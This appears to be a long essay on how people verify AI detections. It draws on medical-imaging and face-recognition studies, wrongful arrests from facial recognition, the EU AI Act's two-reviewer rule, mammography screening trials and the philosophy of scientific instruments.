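In other studies, the AI's answer helped but the explanation added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also had SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding the heatmaps was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so practice may account for part of the rise. The review rated only eight of the studies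 it covered (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested participants who diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of patients' faces. Correct AI predictions often led them to change a wrong first answer to the right one, while wrong predictions either made no clear difference or misled them. Their confidence fell a little after a wrong prediction, and somewhat more if they also saw an explanation. This suggests some of them noticed a problem, but the measurements were too imprecise to confirm it.

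Better assistance often raises people's average accuracy by getting them to accept correct answers, without making them better at catching wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately, using text questions instead of images. On the questions where a model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with brief explanations. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. Reviewers could also have added little, because people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9 per cent of the questions.

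Dratsch suggested several remedies in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Systems could show the probability of each output, hospitals could teach doctors how a system reasons, and doctors could be made to feel accountable for their decisions. Warnings have some experimental support. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings made them less likely to adopt its bias. But the researchers had invented the diseases and the samples, so participants had no medical knowledge to check the AI's suggestions against.

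### Comparing strangers' faces

Matching two photographs of a stranger is much harder than recognising a friend in a poor photograph, but people tend to assume that they are good at faces in general. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) tested people's ability to match strangers' faces, using software that screens passport applications for fraud. The software searched a large collection of passport photographs and returned a list of the faces most like the applicant's. Participants had to say which, if any, showed the same person.

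Students were wrong more than half the time when matching adults' faces and more than 60 per cent of the time when matching children's. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, outscored both groups by about 20 percentage points. These error rates are higher than in earlier tests of face matching, as expected if a search selects lookalikes. Daily practice may have taught the officers little because they seldom found out whether they were right.

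A reviewer normally also knows that the software has reported a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, measured the effect of this knowledge on 376 volunteers, who rated how likely pairs of photographs were to show the same person. Some pairs came with a label indicating that a computer or another person had already judged them to show the same person or different people. The labels moved the volunteers' ratings by about one step on the scale.

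The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, but the label changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces the same. In the mammography study, by contrast, doctors looked less at the cancer. Looking longer would not remove the effect in face matching, because the volunteers were already using the evidence in the photographs and adding the label to it. The label had the same influence whether it came from a computer or a person, although the volunteers said they trusted people less than computers at this task.

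The best evidence that training and selection matter comes from *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). The study used 20 very difficult pairs of photographs. Forensic facial examiners, who had up to three months and could use their own tools, reached a median AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.68 for students. The best software of the time scored 0.96, and software has improved since. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that software's gave better results than averaging two examiners' ratings.

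That last result doesn't apply directly to police work. In the experiment, the examiners and the software rated the same pairs of faces separately, and the researchers then combined their ratings. A police reviewer sees only the faces the software has selected and usually knows how it rated them. The examiners also had three months to decide, and few police reviewers have that long.

### Arrests of the wrong person

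In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams at his home in front of his family because face recognition software had wrongly matched him to a man in a shop's security footage. Jones (2026) recounts that police held him overnight before showing him two images from the footage. "No, this is not me," he said. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The true number could be higher, since an innocent person may not learn that software was involved.

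Police arrested Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they believed the facial recognition match over his alibi. He was later cleared, and he sued in June 2026. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that police let an error-prone system "stand in for an investigation". Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes an arrest in north-east Florida in which the justice system failed an innocent man at nearly every step. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, writes that police erred by treating possible matches as grounds for arrest rather than as leads to investigate.

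On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith of a federal court in Kentucky ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The case concerned Alain Vizcay Osorio, who spent time in jail in 2024 after Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, identified him as the man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. Meredith also refused Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they have violated clearly established law.

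The ruling lets the lawsuit go ahead but doesn't decide it. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and nobody has proved the allegations at trial. The judge also saw good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully described how he arrived at Osorio's name. According to the complaint, the department's policy already treated face recognition only as a source of leads.

A newsletter article by Uniting Now (2026), *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, adds that the search returned both Osorio's old booking photograph and another man's Facebook profile. If so, at least one result had to be wrong, and the detective could have known this without comparing any faces. The article also reports the lawsuit's claim that Osorio looked quite unlike the suspect. If that is true, a close resemblance would not explain the error, and the detective would have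 barely checked the match.

What counts as corroboration matters a great deal, because some evidence only repeats the resemblance. Suppose a match has a 15 per cent chance of being right, and an officer shows a witness a set of photographs that includes the matched person. The witness would pick out the culprit 80 per cent of the time and a close lookalike 60 per cent of the time. If the witness picks the matched person, the chance that the match is right becomes

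(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.60) ≈ 0.19

The witness has added almost nothing, because the software had already selected someone who looks like the culprit. Suppose the police instead find a phone record that places the matched person at the scene. If they would find one for 90 per cent of culprits and 1 per cent of innocent people, the chance rises to

(0.15 × 0.90) / (0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.01) ≈ 0.94

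The phone record helps because whether someone was near the bank doesn't depend on whether they look like the robber. For the same reason, an alibi should carry more weight against a face match than police seem to have given Dillon's.

### Two reviewers under the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which means picking people out from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. An organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover gun detectors, medical scans or checks that a traveller matches their own passport.

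The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A government could therefore waive it for the police, whose mistakes can lead to arrests.

The rule does not apply yet, either. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

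The second review is worth most if the two people make unrelated mistakes. In the example of the watch list, each reviewer keeps 95 per cent of the true alerts and wrongly accepts a share *e* = 0.2 of the false ones. The chance that both accept a false alert is

*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 if these are unrelated to 1 if both always accept the same false alerts. The police act only if both reviewers accept. If the reviewers' mistakes about true alerts are unrelated, about 8.1 of the 9 remain.

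| Correlation *ρ* | False alerts that both accept | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 40% |
| 1 | 20 | 29% |

One reviewer alone reached 30 per cent. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer removes no false alerts and loses a few true ones.

Two reviewers' errors are likely to be substantially correlated. Both reviewers compare the same two photographs, so a close lookalike is likely to fool both. Both usually know that the software has reported a match, which makes them accept a weaker resemblance. If the second reviewer also knows that the first has confirmed the match, they will probably accept an even weaker one, since volunteers in the study by Howard and colleagues responded to another person's verdict as much as to a computer's.

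Hiding the first reader's verdict from the second would remove only the first reader's influence. In the Swedish mammography study, the second reader did not know the first reader's verdict, but both saw the AI's score and marks in a second round of reading. The first readers then changed 66 verdicts from suspicious to clear and 2 from clear to suspicious, and the second reader changed 102 to clear and 4 to suspicious. Having two readers therefore gave little protection from the AI's influence. After the radiologists had discussed the flagged cases, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without the AI, and caught 16 that they had missed without it. They also recalled 14 per cent of healthy women instead of 33 per cent, so the AI's influence was not simply harmful.

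The Act requires "separate" verification by two people, but the official explanation in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73* suggests a weaker requirement than independent judgments. One of the two may be the person operating the system, both may work for the same organisation, and it could be enough for the system to record their checks automatically in its logs. Such a log would show that two people had approved the match, but not whether the second had looked at the faces or only at the first person's approval.

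A stricter organisation could show the second reviewer the two photographs without the software's score or the first reviewer's verdict, and mix them with pairs of lookalikes known to be different people. The reviewer would then have no reason to assume that any given pair matched. New evidence, such as the video that may have helped the district's reviewers at Kenwood, can be more useful than a second opinion on the same picture.

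*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to enforce human oversight rules, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that two trained people had approved each match. Measuring how many of the first reviewer's mistakes the second one catches would require an experiment with known false matches.

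## Checking a detection without being able to see it

Two reviewers who check a face match can at least see both faces. Staff who receive an alert for a gun in a closed bag can't see the gun, and radiologists may see nothing unusual where software has marked a cancer. A sceptic might argue that nobody can check such alerts:

1. To verify a detection, a person must perceive what the system detected.
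2. People cannot perceive some of the things that systems detect.
3. Therefore people cannot verify some detections.

"What the system detected" could mean the pattern in the data that caused the alert, or the thing that the alert reports, such as a gun or a tumour. People don't need to perceive the pattern to verify a detection. Researchers who could not see what distinguished men's retinas from women's still checked their networks' predictions against patients' records. It is more plausible that people must perceive the thing itself, but by that standard, biologists couldn't verify most of what they know about cells.

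### Why biologists trust microscopes

In *Microscopes* (1983), the philosopher of science Ian Hacking asks why biologists believe what their instruments show them. Few biologists know much optics, so Hacking looked at what they do in the laboratory, which includes intervening in what they observe. For example, a biologist can push a fine glass needle into a cell, turn a screw and watch fluid come out of the tip. If the cell changes where and when she acts on it, she has good reason to think that the image shows something real.

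Biologists also compare instruments. An electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets, called dense bodies, which could have been artefacts, or marks made by the instrument itself. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were. The platelets lay on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so he could find the same piece of a cell again under a fluorescence microscope, which works by an unrelated physical process. The dots appeared in the same arrangement in the same square, and within five minutes Skaer knew they were not artefacts.

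Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two such different instruments produced the same false dots. Suppose each picture has 100 places where a dot could appear, and each instrument independently puts five false dots in places chosen at random. The chance that all five match is about one in 75 million. From the match, Skaer could establish that something was there but not what it was, whereas an alert for a gun is correct only if the object is a gun.

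Another argument is that biologists can test microscopes on a grid whose structure they already know. Manufacturers draw the grid and its letters large, in ink, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. Every kind of microscope then shows the same letters the manufacturers drew.

Bas van Fraassen (2001) is more cautious in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, counting only unaided perception as observation. He suggests thinking of a microscope as an engine that makes new images rather than as a window. People can compare a tree's reflection in a lake with the tree itself, but nobody can see a blood platelet without an instrument, so the biologist has to assume that the image matches it. Van Fraassen says that people may reasonably suspend judgment on whether platelets are real.

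Kusch (2015) recounts in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work* that van Fraassen had already answered Hacking in 1985. Van Fraassen pointed out that scientists may have adjusted one microscope until its images agreed with another's, in which case their agreement is no evidence. He also found the argument from the grid circular, because people know that shrinking the grid preserved its letters partly by looking through microscopes. Kusch thinks both replies are sound but notes that they did not persuade most readers, including Hacking.

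If engineers train one cancer detector to reproduce another's outputs, the two will agree even where both are wrong. Two detectors trained on the same radiologists' opinions will also share some of those radiologists' mistakes.

Van Fraassen's general doubt is less of a threat, because most alerts concern things that people can observe by his standard. Anyone can open a bag and look for a gun, just as anyone can look at the tree beside the lake. A surgeon can hold a tumour, but a pathologist needs a microscope to tell whether it is malignant, so a strict follower of van Fraassen would have to suspend judgment about the cancer cells.

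### Reliable processes that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who introduced the term "epistemic opacity", calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the limits of human beings. A biologist can usually find out how her microscope works, but a neural network that performs ten billion multiplications on one image is essentially opaque, because checking them at one per second would take more than 300 years.

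Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote this definition and argue that people can still be justified in believing the results of such a process. They start from reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, someone who owns a reliable espresso machine has reason to expect a good cup tomorrow, even without following what happens inside it.

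Standard reliabilism doesn't require people to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require this, and they list four kinds of evidence:

- verification and validation, or checking that a program computes what its designers intended and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, or checking whether differently built models give the same result
- the past successes and failures of the methods that went into the program
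- the knowledge of experts.

They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends, since each check may need checking. They were also writing about simulations, in which people choose the equations, rather than about trained networks. In one example, two differently built simulations of an epidemic gave close results for when it would peak, but differed by 5 to 10 per cent on how many people it would affect.

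*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) explains that people can read every number in a network but can't know which procedure it carries out. Someone could object that the physics of a microscope, by contrast, is well understood, but people have also relied on instruments that they didn't understand. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, mentions seventeenth-century astronomers, who could not explain how their telescopes magnified, and alchemists, who tested acids with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH. Hacking describes a microscope whose images physicists trusted both when they explained them as shadows of molecules and later, when they explained them as an effect of diffraction.

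Duede has a better version of the objection. Mercury expands the same way whenever it is heated, so once people know the conditions in which a thermometer works, they can rely on it in those conditions. A network has no such physical process linking its output to the world. Two networks with equal scores on a test can behave very differently on new data, and nobody can tell from their weights where either will fail. Duede concludes that scientists can be justified in trusting networks, but not for the reasons they trust instruments or on past accuracy alone.

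This argument is persuasive about conditions that nobody has tested. It is weaker when a hospital keeps comparing a detector's reports with its patients' diagnoses, because the hospital then has evidence from its own working conditions. Duede also accepts that opacity doesn't matter when people can verify an output independently. For example, a biopsy is equally informative whether a network or a radiologist suggested it, or the patient was picked at random.

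### Checks that bypass the image

People have several ways to check a report without seeing what the detector responded to.

| Check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the thing itself | Opening a bag, taking a biopsy | Intrusive, and a needle can miss the spot |
| Waiting | A later diagnosis | The disease may have started after the scan |
| Using another kind of sensor | An ultrasound scan after a mammogram | Both may respond to the same harmless thing |
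| Planting and removing the target | Carrying a replica gun past a detector | Covers only the conditions tried |
| Running a trial judged by outcomes | Screening with and without AI | Tests a procedure, not one report |

Checking a detection with a different kind of sensor guards against artefacts better than against mistaken identity. The Wi-Fi detector at Hempfield and the metal-detecting posts that replaced it work differently, so if both react to the same bag, the cause is probably in the bag. But if the Wi-Fi detector responds mainly to metal, as its false alarms weakly suggest, a steel bottle could set off both. An X-ray of the bag would help more, because it would show the object's shape.

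Planting and removing a target corresponds to Hacking's needle, and it lets staff check a detector without seeing a radio signal. Suppose staff toss a coin to decide which of two identical bags gets a replica pistol, and put a steel bottle in the other. A colleague who doesn't know the result then carries both bags through. If they repeat this ten times with a new toss each time, the chance of the detector picking the right bag every time by luck is 1 in 1,024.

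Staff could also use this method to find the cause of a single alarm. They could send a student's bag through several times, alternately with and without the bottle. If the alarm sounds only when the bottle is inside, they have learned what set it off as well as whether it was correct.

Measuring misses takes more work. A detector that misses one gun in 20 would still have a nearly 5 per cent chance of catching every gun in a test of 60 passes. So a perfect score can't show that the true miss rate is much below 5 per cent, and it applies only to the kinds of gun, bag and crowd in the test.

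### Cancers in scans that doctors had cleared

Doctors can check a cancer detection by waiting to see whether the patient is later diagnosed. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography software on old scans of 115,973 British women and compared its output with what happened to the women in the 39 months after the scans. Radiologists had screened the women in 2015 and 2016 without the software, so its flags could not affect who received further tests.

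Doctors diagnosed 2,001 of the women with cancer. Screening had found 876 of these cancers. Another 336 were interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next, often because the woman notices a symptom. The other 789 turned up at the next screening, about three years later. The software flagged 91.3 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, 25.0 per cent of the interval cancers and 25.1 per cent of those from the next screening, which gives

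(0.913 × 876 + 0.250 × 336 + 0.251 × 789) / 2,001 ≈ 0.541

or 54.1 per cent of all the cancers. The radiologists who first read the scans had flagged 43.7 per cent.

So about 282 of the software's correct flags were for women whose cancer the original screening had not found. Luck can't explain this, because the software flagged only 6.5 per cent of all the women. Random flags would have caught about 6.5 per cent of the later cancers, but the software caught 25 per cent. It also marked the correct breast for 88.0 per cent of the interval cancers it flagged, and the exact lesion for 58.1 per cent.

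These locations help show whether the software detected the tumour or was right for another reason. If it marks the place where doctors later find a tumour, it has probably detected an early sign of that tumour. If it marks the other breast, its report that the woman has cancer may be true only by chance or because the software picked up something about her general risk. Even a mark in the right place isn't conclusive, since the cancer may have started after the scan.

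When an AI system flags a scan in which radiologists see nothing, the hospital can have them discuss the case. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which scans with a high AI score went to such a discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and this worked better than the conventional arrangement. But the people in the discussion look at the same image again, so they may dismiss a cancer that nobody can see in it. An ultrasound or MRI scan would give them new evidence.

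### The Swedish screening trial

In January 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet the full results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the group without AI. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, it found 71.1 per cent of cancers with AI and 60.0 per cent without.

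HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The rate with AI was 12 per cent lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial's main aim was to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20 per cent higher, and it succeeded.

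The share of cancers detected at screening rose from 73.8 per cent to 80.5 per cent with AI, mostly because screening found more cancers and less because fewer appeared afterwards. In the AI group, 19.5 per cent of the cancers were interval cancers, at 1.55 per 1,000 women, so screening found about 6.4 per 1,000. The same calculation gives about 5.0 in the other group. If screening with AI had found only 5.0, with the same rate of interval cancers, it would have detected about 76 per cent of the cancers.

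Some cancers found at screening grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, so finding more of them raises the detection rate without helping anyone. Interval cancers are a stricter test because they appear whether or not anyone believed the software. The fall in their number is encouraging but uncertain, though Diagnostic Imaging reports that fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group had unfavourable characteristics.

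No one in the trial had to know what the software responded to. The trial assigned women to AI screening at random, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways, and then compared their outcomes. But radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial tested the software and the radiologists together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends reliabilism to such teams and treats a gain from working together as one sign that their joint results are reliable. The trial doesn't show what would happen if a hospital acted on flags that its radiologists rejected.

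### A good record and a true report

A trial like this gives people reason to trust a procedure, but it doesn't verify what the software reports about any one woman. In the British study, the software flagged about 65 women in every 1,000, and about 9.3 of those 65 had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. A flagged woman therefore had roughly a one in seven chance of having cancer or developing it soon, which justifies another test but not an operation. If a biopsy finds cancer, that verifies the report, and she no longer needs to rely on the software's track record.

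The record also depends on which cases people count. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman, 2022) raises this as a general question for reliabilism. The British software flagged 10.9 per cent of the women scanned on one newer model of mammography machine, compared with 6.3 per cent on an older model from the same manufacturer. Unless cancer was much more common among the women scanned on the newer machine, a flag on one of its scans was weaker evidence of cancer. The figure of one in seven, which is right for the whole study, may therefore be wrong for an individual woman.

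Humphreys raised a different problem, which he called "statistically insignificant but serious errors". Software could be right about 9,999 scans in 10,000, and so 99.99 per cent accurate, yet report nothing on a scan with an obvious large tumour. Humphreys held that such an error should end people's trust in an algorithm. Durán defends reliabilism by setting out conditions meant to prevent these errors. Humphreys has a point, because a mistake that no radiologist would make suggests that the software doesn't work as its users had assumed, which would give them less reason to expect it to stay as accurate.

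### When the record is misleading

A detector's measured accuracy depends on the ground truth used to score it, which often comes from people who looked at the same images. If Kelly, Wilson and colleagues had counted only the cancers found at screening, their software would have seemed to catch 91.3 per cent instead of 54.1, and its 282 flags for cancers found later would have counted as false alarms. The lower figure is probably too low, since some of the later cancers did not exist at the time of the scan, but the higher one mostly measures agreement with radiologists.

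A system that agrees more with radiologists doesn't necessarily find more of the cancers they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one commercial product. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent for the older one. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figure hardly changed, at 44.5 per cent for the newer version and 45.0 per cent for the older one.

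Doctors can also overestimate the share of cancers the software catches if they follow up only the people it flags. Suppose 100 women in 10,000 have cancer, and the software flags 60 of them along with 500 healthy women. Biopsies show that 60 of the 560 flagged women have cancer, a precision of about 11 per cent, but the hospital doesn't know about the 40 women the software missed. If ten of them return with symptoms, the hospital might calculate that the software catches 60 cancers in 70, or 86 per cent, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

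The hospital could give another kind of scan to 1,000 of the unflagged women, chosen at random. About four of them would have one of the missed cancers. That is enough to show that the 86 per cent figure is too high, but not to estimate the true one well. Schools that search only the students who set off a detector also don't know what it misses, and random searches are harder to justify to parents.

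A system with a good record in one setting may also perform worse in another. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues installed their software at 12 London sites in 2023, where it read new scans without affecting anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using data from 2016. The software flagged 11.3 per cent of women at one screening service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. It still ranked scans as accurately as before, so the researchers raised the thresholds, and its rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

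They noticed the excess flags within about two weeks. Extra misses would have taken far longer to detect, because screening at the first service found only 23 cancers during the whole study. If the software had started catching 80 per cent of such cancers instead of 90, it would have missed about two more, which could easily happen by chance.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls such systems "locally" reliable, using the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgment of local doctors. This mismatch does not show that the doctors were right.

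A software update can have the same effect as a move. The Swedish trial used version 1.7, the older of the two versions compared above, so a hospital that installs version 2.1 is relying on a trial of different software. Version 2.1 may well be better, but the trial's follow-up of these women does not show that.

### Reports that no fact could settle

All these checks assume that there is a fact to find. But some systems report emotions, personality or suspicious behaviour, and people don't agree on what would make such a report true. Goldenfein notes that one branch of this work is called "apparent personality analysis". The word "apparent" is apt when the training labels come from strangers' impressions of faces, because the system can then learn to predict what strangers will think of a face. Researchers can verify those predictions by asking more strangers, but they can't learn from the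 answers what the person is like.

With emotions, the outside checks may conflict. A camera system classifies a woman as angry, she says she is only tired, and her pulse is fast. The pulse reading comes from a second kind of sensor, but it can't distinguish anger from fear or the effects of climbing stairs. Her own word is better evidence, but she might be hiding her anger or not have noticed it. When Skaer's two microscopes gave the same result, he knew what they had both detected, but people checking the camera system would first have to decide whether anger means a feeling, an expression or a way of behaving.

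Hacking tells a similar story about biology. In 1947, Life magazine printed an electron micrograph as the first photograph of the gene. The biologist G. S. Stent later said the title made no sense, because nobody yet had a clear enough idea of what a gene was. Better theories eventually solved that problem. *The Unphotographable* (Peraica, 2024) contrasts blurred early photographs of Jupiter, which stronger telescopes could improve on, with photographs of spirits, which rely on the viewer already believing in spirits. It isn't yet clear whether emotion detectors are more like the photographs of Jupiter or the photographs of spirits.

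Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to separate "criminal" from "non-criminal" faces in about 1,850 identity photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the first result wasn't mere memorisation. Durán argues that the result still doesn't justify believing that someone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network didn't account for.

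Researchers can sometimes check a detection only against the ground truth for a different category. For example, they could test a network that labels faces as criminal against police and court records, which can settle whether someone has a conviction or is wanted. The records can't settle whether there is a criminal type of face, because a conviction changes a man's label without changing his face.

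Reports of suspicious behaviour are also hard to check because acting on a report can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Suppose software at a railway station reports a man as suspicious, and a guard stops him before he has stolen anything. The operator can say that the guard prevented a theft, the man can say that it was a false alarm, and nothing that happens afterwards will show who is right. The operator could test the reports in general by withholding a random half of them from the guards and comparing how often those people went on to steal with how often other passengers did. But the operator would first have to replace "suspicious" with a specific event, such as a theft in the next ten minutes.
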